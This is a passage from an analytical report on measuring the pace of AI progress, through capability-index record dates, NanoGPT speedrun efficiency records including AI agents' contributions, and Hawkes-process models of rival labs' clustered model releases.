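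Since 2024 the records have also been more evenly spaced than a Poisson process would produce, with a coefficient of variation of about 0.5, so the plain Laplace test understates the evidence for a trend. It overstates the evidence in the longer series from GPT-4, which the year-long gap makes slightly more irregular than a Poisson process. For the list that ends on 30 September, the Lewis–Robinson correction lowers the statistic from GPT-4 to 2.0 (p = 0.02) and raises the one from Claude 3 Opus to 1.2 (p = 0.11). This brings the two results closer, but still only the one from GPT-4 is significant at the 5% level.

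### Frequency times jump size

The speed of capability growth depends on both the number of records and how much each one improves on the last. The release of o3 in April 2025 divides the period since Claude 3 Opus into two stretches of about fourteen months each (own calculations).

| | Claude 3 Opus to o3 | o3 to Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 29 February 2024 to 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 to 9 June 2026 |
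| New records | 7 | 9 |
| Average gap | 59 days | 47 days |
| Average jump | 2.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Gain per year | 18 points | 13 points |

Records became about a quarter more frequent, but the average jump shrank by more than 40%, so the frontier gained fewer points per year in the second period. Judging by record dates alone, progress would have seemed to be accelerating when it was slowing down. The pattern matches both the effect of extra releases in the Ballerini–Resnick model and Segreto's account of smaller updates between flagship models.

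The slowdown is uncertain, because o1-mini and o1 account for more than 60% of the gain in the first period. A later period was likely to look slower unless it included a change as large as the arrival of reasoning models.

The end date matters as much. If the second period runs to 1 September 2026, and so includes the open gap after Fable 5, the gain falls to 11 points a year. If it runs to Fable 5.2's 174 points in November, the gain rises to 17, close to the first period's 18. The second period then has at least 12 records, one every 48 days or less on average, with an average jump of 2.2 points or less (own calculations). Measured to November, progress barely changed pace but came in somewhat smaller and more frequent steps.

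### Record lists that change after the fact

Unlike a release date, a model's ECI score can change after the model is released. Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once, so new models and new test results can change the scores of old models even if nobody has retested them. When two models have similar scores, a small change can create or remove a record.

Claude Fable 5 gained and lost its record in this way within three months. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that the model had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point and was the first Anthropic model to lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

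| Edition of the index | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Was Fable 5 a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June 2026 | 161 | 160 | Yes |
| Around the start of July 2026 | 161.00 | 161.29 | No |
| 1 September 2026 | 162.48 | 161.71 | Yes |

The statistical uncertainty is much larger than these differences. In the September edition, the 90% interval is 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If the two errors were independent, the chance that Fable 5 is the stronger model would be about 60% (own calculation). Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 0.12 points less than GPT-5.5 Pro, so another small revision could give it a record too.

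This single entry changes the result of the trend test. Any conclusion therefore depends on which edition of the data the analyst downloaded, and warrants little confidence. Without Fable 5, the Laplace statistic from GPT-4 to 1 September falls from 1.76 to 1.44, and the p-value rises from 0.04 to 0.08 (own calculation).

Wrong dates can have the same effect as revised scores. The Epoch AI edition with data to December 2025 gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024. By those figures, Gemini 1.5 Pro led in the summer of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.0, never held the record. The September 2026 edition separates two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The May version scores 127.2 and the September version 132.7, and neither is a record. The older edition had apparently combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date.

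The choice of model variants also affects which records are counted. In the older edition, GPT-5.2 scores about two points lower than Gemini 3 Pro, so there is no new record in December 2025. In the later edition, GPT-5.2 scores slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro, and the newly added GPT-5.2 Pro scores higher than both.

Globaïa's November chart gives GPT-4 a starting score of 122 points rather than 126. If that score were right and all other scores were unchanged, a version of GPT-4 Turbo would have taken the record in January 2024, five weeks before Claude 3 Opus. But Epoch's September table gives 121.9 points to a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the chart may show the score of the wrong version.

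Measurement error also pushes records upwards, because the model with the highest score is often one whose error happened to be positive. If errors were independent and of the size that Epoch reports, the best score among four equally good models would exceed their true ability by about two points on average (own calculation). That is more than the average jump between o3 and Fable 5. As more models reach the frontier, this effect can produce small records without real progress.

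*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rebuilds the index and gives the leading models different scores from Epoch's. It uses more benchmarks than Epoch but drops eight that are easy for humans, and it treats each setting for how long a model thinks as a separate model.

Scores on other indexes also can't always be compared over time. Globaïa used the Artificial Analysis index until November 2026, then switched to Epoch's because version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index had re-scored only the newest models. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the Artificial Analysis index in September, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* later reported a score of 57 for Astra. An analyst who compared the two scores directly would wrongly conclude that Astra was less capable than Fable 5.1.

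An analyst can guard against such errors by using one edition of one index throughout and checking whether the result holds without the records set by the smallest margins. In the test above, requiring a gain of at least one point removes four records, and the result from GPT-4 is no longer statistically significant. The result from Claude 3 Opus was already not significant.

### Epoch's study of acceleration

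Studying the level of the frontier instead of counting records avoids some of these problems, since a revision of half a point hardly moves a curve that has climbed 36 points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study published in April, took this approach with four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
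- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, the shape that a runaway process would follow. To compare them, Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, predicted later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by the size of their errors over the six months after the fitted data. This test is demanding because a flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly.

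Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted all three best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch suggests that laboratories have not trained models for such restricted conditions, but notes that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

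The study faced the same problem of confusing release frequency with progress. If capability rises steadily by 14 points a year, a chart of the best model available on each day will lag the true level because it stays flat between releases. The average lag is 7 points with yearly releases and 0.6 points with monthly releases. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would therefore raise the chart by an extra 6.4 points with no change in underlying progress (own calculation).

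Epoch addressed this with daily interpolation, drawing a straight line from each record to the next and giving every day a value on that line. In the example, the interpolated series rises by 14 points a year under either schedule. Each day also has the same weight in the fit, so a busy month doesn't count for more than a quiet one. However, the method credits part of each jump to the days before the release. Epoch reached the same main conclusions with this method and with three other ways of preparing the data, so more frequent releases can't explain the acceleration it found.

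The study is weaker evidence about the cause and the future shape of the trend. Several other curves that bend upwards predicted almost as well as the two straight lines, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. Epoch calls its method for ranking the curves approximate, not a formal statistical test. The three accelerating measures focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and laboratories have trained their models most intensively. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as developers started using more reinforcement learning and more computing power at answer time, so the data can't separate their effects.

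The date of the change is uncertain too. The older Epoch AI analysis found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. If that date is accurate, reasoning models can't fully explain the change.

If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, frontier benchmark scores should keep rising faster. A single change of slope followed by a new straight line looks more like one improvement in method. In its September analysis, Epoch AI found that frontier scores had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

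The November record could be the first sign of another bend in the trend. Epoch's straight line reaches 168 points in mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174 for the next model on the frontier. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that interval. A score this high would be unusual under the old trend but not extraordinary, particularly as any of several models released since Epoch fitted the line could have reached it.

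The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so comparing the frontier with these two points avoids most of the problem of revisions. The frontier took 413 days to rise from the first to the second, or about 18 points a year. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, it rose about 19 points a year. Measured only to Fable 5 in June, the second rate would be 15 (own calculations). So even with the November jump, the public frontier has risen only slightly faster since GPT-5 than in the year before it.

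According to Globaïa's summary, METR's study of Anthropic found a much sharper change, from about 15 to about 29 points a year on the company's own version of the index. Adding other laboratories' models reduced the speed-up from 1.9 times to 1.4. METR considered two explanations. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025, in which case part of its speed-up was catching up and the lower figure is more accurate. Or rivals may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, in which case the lower figure understates the change. It isn't possible to tell from public records which explanation is right, because METR's data included unreleased models.

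## Efficiency records in public training contests

A training contest fixes its measure in advance, whereas Epoch AI can revise a model's index score long after the model's release. The best documented is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 processors and a fixed set of training text. Their model must reach a validation loss of 3.28, a measure of how badly it predicts text outside its training data. The starting point was AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of OpenAI's GPT-2 (small), which took 45 minutes to train.

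*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) lists the date, training time and contributors for each record in the contest. The log starts with Karpathy's baseline on 28 May 2024. It had 82 entries by April 2026, according to a July study of the contest by METR (2026). In late May 2026, a student team reported a time of 81.2 seconds, 33 times as fast as the baseline (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*).

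Loss varies randomly between training runs, so contestants must show at the 1% significance level that their average loss meets the target. For a record submitted in December 2025, varunneal (2025) listed 14 runs. One missed the target, but the average loss was 3.2787. A method whose expected loss was exactly on the target would have about a 0.03% chance of averaging that low (own calculation).

The log isn't perfectly consistent. The organisers changed the timing rules after record 21, which added several seconds to that record's official time. They also waived the loss test for changes that affect only computing speed. They later found that records 22 to 25 had probably missed the target loss by about 0.001, but let them stand.

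### Bursts of records and smaller savings

The table leaves out the baseline. A copy of the log gives exact dates up to 24 October 2025, and METR's totals extend the count to March 2026. The average savings are geometric means, adjusted for the change in timing (own calculations).

| Period | New records | Best time at the end | Average saving per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May to June 2024 | 1 | 31.4 minutes | 30% |
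| July to September 2024 | 0 | 31.4 minutes | – |
| October to December 2024 | 15 | 3.57 minutes | 13% |
| January to March 2025 | 4 | 2.93 minutes | 4.8% |
| April to June 2025 | 3 | 2.97 minutes | 0.5% |
| July to September 2025 | 15 | 2.45 minutes | 1.3% |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 2 | 2.35 minutes | 2.1% |
| 25 October 2025 to March 2026 | 37 | 1.43 minutes | 1.3% |

Records came in bursts. Half of the gaps between records up to October 2025 lasted four days or less, but the longest lasted 120 days (June to October 2024) and another lasted 118 days (January to May 2025). Those two gaps took up 46% of the period. The coefficient of variation of the gaps is about 2, twice the value for a Poisson process (own calculations).

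Such strong clustering makes a trend harder to establish. For the dated records, the Laplace statistic is 2.1 (p = 0.02), which would normally count as evidence of a rising rate. The Lewis–Robinson correction for uneven gaps lowers it to 1.0 (p = 0.15). Extending the series to the end of April 2026, with approximate dates for the last 41 records, raises the corrected statistic to about 2.2 (p ≈ 0.01). Records probably became more frequent, but most of the evidence comes from the six months after October 2025 (own calculations).

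The saving per record fell sharply and then levelled off. The best time fell by 89% in the last quarter of 2024 but by only 17% in the third quarter of 2025, although each quarter had 15 records. METR finds that the average proportional saving has been steady since early 2025.

The early savings were large partly because contestants were catching up with published research. In an April analysis of the first 77 records, METR (2026) classified most of the first 20 as known techniques that contestants had imported or adapted. Only one of those 20 introduced a new idea, the Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. A third of the later records introduced new ideas.

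Records became more frequent while the saving per record held steady, so progress sped up. The best time fell by 7% in the seven months to 23 August 2025 and by 49% in the next seven (own calculations). This is unlike progress on the capability index, where records became more frequent but smaller.

 The break at August is one that the data suggested, so the contrast probably overstates the change.

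### The effort behind the records

The number of records also depends on how many people are trying. During the 118-day lull in early 2025, contestants set six records on the speedrun's second track, which uses a larger model and had opened that January. Several of these contestants were regulars from the first track, so part of the lull may be due to people switching tracks.

In the burst that followed, between 3 September and 4 October, 7 of the 12 records were set by classiclarryd, a contributor who first appears in the log in July 2025 (own count). A post on LessWrong, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, lists 16 separate improvements, none of which saved more than about four seconds, so no single discovery explains the burst.

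If contestants make $a(t)$ attempts per month and a share $q(t)$ of them succeed, the record rate is

$$r(t) = a(t)\,q(t).$$

Doubling the number of attempts produces as many extra records as doubling the success rate, but only a higher success rate suggests that contestants or their tools have become better at research. Counting records per attempt separates these two causes. In the Poisson regression used earlier for releases, this means replacing the length of each period with the number of attempts in it, $A_i$. A positive growth rate then means that the share of attempts that succeed is rising.

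$A_i$ can't be determined from the speedrun's log, because the log omits failures. The student team ran dozens of failed experiments to save 0.6 seconds. Two leading contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

METR tried to estimate hours of work instead. The two contributors it interviewed recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then scaled those estimates up to match the interviews. The total came to about 1,650 hours, and the rate since early 2025 was stable at 16 hours per 1% saved. Taken literally, these estimates mean that progress sped up because people put in more hours, with each hour achieving no more than before.

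The estimate is too weak to support that conclusion. METR asked the judge how long one experienced engineer would need for each change, so if AI tools cut a 13-hour job to five hours, the estimate would still be 13 hours. The judge's figures also matched the contributors' recollections poorly. METR left out some 500 hours of background thinking and discussion that one contributor reported, equal to 30% of its total for everyone (own calculation).

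### Measuring attempts directly

Experiments with AI agents can record every attempt. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, gives agents 134 long tasks in areas such as software engineering, science and mathematics. Each agent works for at least 12 hours and can submit its work to a hidden judge as often as the task allows. The benchmark's software keeps every submission, so an analyst can separate how often an agent submits from how often a submission beats the agent's previous best. The software also scores the work at fixed intervals without notifying the agent, which captures progress between submissions.

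ByteDance's researchers conclude that results depend on how agents use their experience as well as on how many attempts they make. In their comparison, continuous runs did better than independent restarts. If each attempt were another draw from the same distribution, restarting would do no harm. The success rate $q$ therefore depends on what the agent has learned from earlier attempts as well as on the model.

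Averaged over many tasks, the best score so far followed the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest attainable score, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and $\beta$ here sets the steepness of the curve. Late in a run, the remaining distance to the maximum shrinks roughly as $t^{-\beta}$, so each further hour brings less. Falling returns are thus the normal result of steady effort by one agent on one task, and a contest that keeps its pace needs new people, better tools or new ideas.

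The researchers also estimate that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months among models released since September 2025, but this covers less than a year of releases. The estimate is also for agents working alone on tasks that start from scratch, whereas agents in the speedrun start from code that dozens of people have already optimised.

### AI agents in the speedrun

In mid-2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether AI agents could reproduce each human record from the one before it. Agents built on leading reasoning models of the time, such as R1 and o3-mini, failed to match the human savings, even when given detailed explanations of the exact code changes.

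The first record credited to an agent came that September, when a system from the company Hiverge cut the time from 2.656 to 2.625 minutes. Three more followed by March 2026, from the systems Locus, Aster and Station. All four were specialised research systems, and each record is also credited to a person. *Aster* (2026) reports that its system took eight iterations to cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, and puts the savings from the first three systems at 0.9% to 1.6%. Savings of this size were ordinary for records of the period. Station also found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

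These four records, out of 46 from Hiverge's to the 77th, did not change the overall rate much. The three savings that *Aster* lists add up to about 4%, while the best time fell by 46% over the same period (own calculations). The September burst had begun before Hiverge's record. But the log credits only declared agents, so it doesn't show how much other contributors relied on AI assistants.

In May 2026, agents overtook people on a newer track, where contestants try to use the fewest training steps and can change little except the optimizer and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 processor-hours over two weeks. At an assumed $2 an hour, that computing would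 cost $28,000 (own calculation), whereas the two contributors METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on all their records.

The agents were also less independent than the result suggests. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. The agents drew heavily on methods that people published during the contest. When the staff required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods. This raises the number of attempts more than the chance that any one of them is a real advance.

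In its July study, METR tested agents working without human help. It gave six models the code of record 78, from March 2026, and up to $10,000 each for computing and model use. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The two newest models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cut the time by about 1.5% and 1%, equal to one or two typical human records. The speedrun's maintainer judged roughly 70% of their ideas good enough to accept, but said most were minor adjustments. METR concludes that autonomous agents have so far had little effect on progress in the contest.

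GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants and ended up with five main changes, four of which the maintainer would accept. That is a success rate of 0.6% (own calculation), although many variants were near-copies of each other rather than separate ideas.

With so many attempts, some could also satisfy the contest's rules by luck. If 650 variants all exactly matched the target loss on average, six or seven would pass a 1% significance test by chance (own calculation). METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times, and the weaker models' gains disappeared. In a contest that accepts agents' submissions without such checks, the rate of new records could rise through chance alone.

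Another company, Recursive, claims a stronger result. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) reports state-of-the-art results from an automated system on three benchmarks, including one for the training speed of small models. This is the company's own claim, and a best result at one moment doesn't show whether records have become more frequent.

### From a small contest to a large laboratory

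A speedrun record measures a percentage saving in reaching an unchanged target, and its date, unlike a model's release date, doesn't depend on a marketing plan. The code is public, so others can rerun it and trace where the saving came from. The LessWrong post *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* used AI tools to estimate the number of arithmetic operations behind each record. It found that this number fell about as fast as training time, which suggests that most of the gain came from needing less computation rather than from using the processors more efficiently.

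Some of these savings carry over to larger models. Moonshot AI used Muon to train Kimi K2, a frontier-scale model. In January 2026, Karpathy wrote that many recent improvements to his training project, nanochat, had come from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said he could now train a model that beats the original GPT-2, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, for about $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019.

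Even that model is tiny by commercial standards, and the speedrun's main track uses one with only 124 million parameters. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. A contest held at one small model size can miss these innovations and reward methods that work only at that size. *Modded-NanoGPT* states that some of its methods are unlikely to scale.

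The rules also exclude much of what a laboratory works on. Contestants can't change the training text, although better data is one of the main ways to improve a commercial model. The contest covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. Testing is also much cheaper in the contest than at a laboratory. A contestant can repeat a two-minute run 14 times to confirm a saving of less than 1%, while METR notes that checking a pretraining method at frontier scale may cost millions of dollars. AI agents that succeed by making thousands of cheap attempts would have less of an advantage at that scale.

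## Releases that trigger other releases

Unlike a speedrun contestant, a company with a finished model may time its launch around a rival's. If one launch triggers others, the trend tests above are less reliable.

### Launches that came close together

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) reports that the launches came within minutes of each other. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude*, OpenAI timed its announcement to coincide with Anthropic's.

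Each company releases about seven models a year. If both picked working days at random, they would have about an 18% chance of launching on the same day at least once in a year (own calculation). Launching within minutes of each other is harder to explain by chance, unless both companies habitually announce at the same hour. But they also had a shared reason to launch that week, because both advertised during the Super Bowl that Sunday.

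The July cluster involved more companies. According to Artificial Analysis, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 followed within two days, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Even if the release rate had stayed constant at Segreto's average for 2026, there would be about a 60% chance of at least one stretch with four launches in eight days between January and mid-July (own calculation).

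Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Two days is far too short a time to develop a model in response to another, so launches this close together can show at most that a company timed the release of a model it had already finished.

### Evidence that a rival moved a launch date

The best-documented case is GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.1 on 12 November, 97 days later. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then declared an internal "code red". The Independent's *OpenAI rushes out new AI model after ‘code red’ declared* (2025) reported that OpenAI would launch GPT-5.2 earlier than planned because of pressure from competitors. 9to5Mac gave an expected date of 9 December and described the model as OpenAI's first response to Gemini 3. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1.

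Both reports rely on The Verge, which cited people familiar with OpenAI's plans, so they are not independent. OpenAI also disputed the link. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red. The code red could still have had a smaller effect by bringing forward a model that OpenAI was already preparing. It seems likely that OpenAI moved the date, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

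A few days after Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) mentions speculation that US laboratories hold back trained models to release in response to rivals. According to the paper, this sequence of releases is consistent with such a strategy, but no known public evidence confirms it.

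Laboratories may also have reasons to avoid each other's release dates. *Racing to Release* (2026) studied modified versions of open models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Versions that came out later got less recognition, which is a reason to hurry, but so did versions that came out at crowded times, which is a reason to wait for a quieter week. Most of these releases are not flagship launches with a marketing budget, so the result may not apply to large laboratories.

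If OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward from January to December, the launches bunched together but their total number stayed the same. The total rises only if the whole schedule moves forward or if a company releases a model it would otherwise have skipped.

### The Hawkes process

The standard model of events that trigger further events is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, review its uses, which include aftershocks, retaliation between gangs and trading in financial markets. In its most common form, the rate at time $t$ is

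$$\lambda^*(t) = \lambda_0 + \sum_{t_i < t} \eta\beta\, e^{-\beta(t - t_i)}.$$

The model has three parameters:

- The background rate $\lambda_0$ is the rate of releases that no earlier release triggered.
- The branching ratio $\eta$ is the average number of further releases that one release directly triggers.
- The decay rate $\beta$ sets how quickly the effect fades. The average delay between a release and one that it triggers is $1/\beta$.

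Suppose the background rate is 0.05 releases a day, the branching ratio is 0.5 and the average delay is ten days. After a long quiet spell, a release raises the rate by $\eta\beta = 0.05$, from 0.05 to 0.10 a day. This increase then halves every seven days. Added up over all later days, it comes to half a release, which is the branching ratio.

The long-run average rate, $\bar\lambda$, follows from taking the average of both sides of the formula. Past releases occur at the average rate $\bar\lambda$, and each contributes $\eta$ in total, so

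$$\bar\lambda = \lambda_0 + \eta\bar\lambda, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \bar\lambda = \frac{\lambda_0}{1-\eta}.$$

Counting generations gives the same answer. Each background release directly triggers $\eta$ others on average, these trigger $\eta^2$, and so on, so the expected size of the whole family is $1 + \eta + \eta^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\eta)$. The sum is finite only if the branching ratio $\eta$ is below 1.

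| Background rate per day | Branching ratio | Average rate per day | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 20 days |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 10 days |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 5 days |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 5 days |

The last two rows have the same average rate for different reasons. In the third, laboratories produce twice as many releases of their own accord, perhaps because their research has sped up. In the fourth, they only react more strongly to each other's releases. Counting releases doesn't distinguish these cases, even if the rise is real and statistically significant.

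SwiftAlerts' claim that each release helps a company produce the next also describes triggering, but within one laboratory. If the branching ratio is below 1, such feedback raises the average rate without making it grow indefinitely. If the ratio is above 1, the average rate eventually grows exponentially, by a factor of $e^{\beta(\eta-1)}$ per unit of time. With an average delay of 60 days, a ratio of about 1.1 would produce the 82% annual growth estimated from Segreto's tally (own calculation). A Poisson process without feedback has the same average growth if its rate rises by 82% a year.

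To separate feedback within a laboratory from rivalry between laboratories, the model needs a separate branching ratio for the effect of each laboratory's releases on its own later releases and on those of every other laboratory. Five laboratories would require 25 branching ratios, and SwiftAlerts' tally has only 44 releases from which to estimate them.

### How triggering weakens a trend test

Triggered releases make counts more variable, and the branching ratio determines by how much. Let $S$ be the size of a family, meaning a background release together with everything that descends from it. Background releases form a Poisson process. Over a long window of length $T$, the total count therefore has a mean of $\lambda_0 T\,E[S]$ and a variance of $\lambda_0 T\,E[S^2]$. When each release triggers a Poisson-distributed number of others, the family size satisfies

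$$E[S] = \frac{1}{1-\eta}, \qquad E[S^2] = \frac{1}{(1-\eta)^3},$$

so that

$$\frac{\text{Var}(N)}{E[N]} = \frac{E[S^2]}{E[S]} = \frac{1}{(1-\eta)^2}.$$

For a Poisson process this ratio is 1. With a branching ratio of 0.5 it is 4, so the standard deviation doubles and a test statistic that assumes a Poisson process should be halved. The table applies this correction to the Laplace statistic of 4.3 for Segreto's three-year series (own calculations).

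| Branching ratio | Variance relative to Poisson | True false-alarm rate of a 5% test | Corrected Laplace statistic | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 4.3 | 0.00001 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 11% | 3.2 | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 21% | 2.2 | 0.016 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 34% | 1.1 | 0.14 |

The three-year rise would stay significant at the 5% level for any ratio up to about 0.6. Two weaker results would lose significance at a ratio of 0.5. The p-value would rise from 0.035 to 0.18 for Segreto's comparison of 2025 with 2026, and from 0.006 to 0.11 for Anthropic and OpenAI together (own calculations).

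The data show little sign of a ratio that high. Segreto's yearly counts lie very close to a line of steady growth. A fit at least as close would occur about a third of the time under a Poisson process, but only about one time in ten with a ratio of 0.5 (own calculation). But four yearly counts are too few to rule out the higher ratio. The correction is also too severe if companies mainly shift their release dates, because a release that comes a few weeks early adds little to the variation in yearly totals.

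### Fitting the model to release dates

Analysts usually fit a Hawkes process by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed dates most probable. The logarithm of the likelihood is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\lambda^*(t_i) - \int_0^T \lambda^*(t)\,dt,$$

and for the exponential form the integral is

$$\lambda_0 T + \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - e^{-\beta(T-t_i)}\right).$$

The sum of logarithms is large when the model assigns a high rate to the days with releases. The integral is the expected total number of releases, and subtracting it penalises a model that assigns a high rate to every day.

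No formula gives the best parameters directly, so a computer has to search for them. Laub and colleagues warn that the likelihood can be almost flat near its maximum, and the result then depends on where the search starts. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2013) describes a way to simplify the search. At the maximum, the integral equals the observed number of events, so the background rate can be calculated from the other two parameters and the computer only has to search for those two.

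If two launches on the same day are given identical times and the analyst treats one as following the other, the likelihood rises without limit as $\beta$ grows. The fit then amounts to one release triggering the other with no delay. Even launches recorded minutes apart, like the two on 5 February, could dominate a fit to a few dozen dates.

When event times are uncertain, Filimonov and Sornette place each event at random within the interval in which it could have occurred. Too narrow an interval can inflate the estimated branching ratio. They simulated a Poisson process of trades, grouped the trades into one-second packages, and then spread each package over only a millisecond. The fitted branching ratio was about 0.86, although no trade had triggered another.

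A good fit to a Hawkes process means little unless the process explains the release dates better than a simpler model does. The natural simpler model is a Poisson process with a steadily rising rate, $e^{a+bt}$. The two can be compared with the Akaike information criterion, $2k - 2\ell$, where $k$ is the number of parameters, $\ell$ is the maximized log-likelihood, and a lower value is better. The Hawkes process has three parameters and the rising-rate model has two, so the Hawkes process gets a lower value only if its log-likelihood is higher by more than 1.

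A better comparison combines the two:

$$\lambda^*(t) = e^{a+bt} + \sum_{t_i<t}\eta\beta\,e^{-\beta(t-t_i)}.$$

The analyst then tests whether $\eta$ is above zero once the model allows for the trend. This can be done by simulating thousands of release histories from the trend-only model, fitting the models with and without triggering to each, and counting how often triggering improves the fit at least as much as it does for the real dates. The usual tables for likelihood-ratio tests don't apply, because $\eta$ can't be negative and $\beta$ has no effect when $\eta$ is zero.

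The last step is to check the residuals by time rescaling. The analyst replaces each release date by the number of releases that the fitted model expected up to then,

$$\xi_i = \int_0^{t_i}\hat\lambda^*(t)\,dt.$$

This stretches busy periods and compresses quiet ones. If the model is right, the $\xi_i$ form a Poisson process with a rate of 1, so the gaps between them are exponential with a mean of 1. The quantities $1 - e^{-(\xi_i - \xi_{i-1})}$ are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can check this by comparing the sample's distribution with the theoretical one, and the Ljung–Box test can check whether neighbouring values are correlated.

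### Why a changing background looks like triggering

A Hawkes model with a constant background can attribute a busy period only to releases triggering each other. If the background itself rises and falls, the fitted branching ratio is too high. Filimonov and Sornette measured this error on simulated data with a known branching ratio.

| Simulated data | True branching ratio | Fitted ratio |
|---|---|---|
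| Two stretches with different branching ratios | 0.5, then 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Two stretches with different branching ratios | 0.5, then 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Two stretches with backgrounds that differ by 40% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Two stretches with backgrounds that differ by 60% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Poisson process with a different rate each day | 0 | About 1 |

For the last row, they took the daily activity in a stock-index future from 1998 to 2012 and simulated independent events at each day's actual rate. No event triggered another, yet the fitted model put the market on the edge of a runaway process for almost the whole period. The residual checks did not reveal the mistake, so a model can pass them and still be wrong about the cause.

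Their paper was part of a dispute over whether financial markets operate at a ratio close to 1, as Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud had claimed. Filimonov and Sornette had estimated 0.7 to 0.8, so they had a reason to look for faults in the higher figure. But their simulations don't depend on who is right about markets.

The background rate of AI releases has changed by far more than 60%. In Segreto's tally, it roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026. Suppose releases follow a Poisson process whose rate grows 82% a year, with as many events as his tally. The variance of the counts in successive 120-day periods would then be about three times what a constant rate would produce. An analyst who attributed all the excess variance to triggering would infer a branching ratio of about 0.43, although the true value is zero (own calculation).

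Shared dates have a similar effect. On 18 September 2007, trading jumped at about 14:00 because the US Federal Reserve announced an unexpectedly low interest rate. Traders were reacting to the same news, but a Hawkes model attributes much of a burst like this to earlier trades. Filimonov and Sornette excluded days with scheduled announcements from their analysis. Conferences and holidays can bunch AI launches in the same way.

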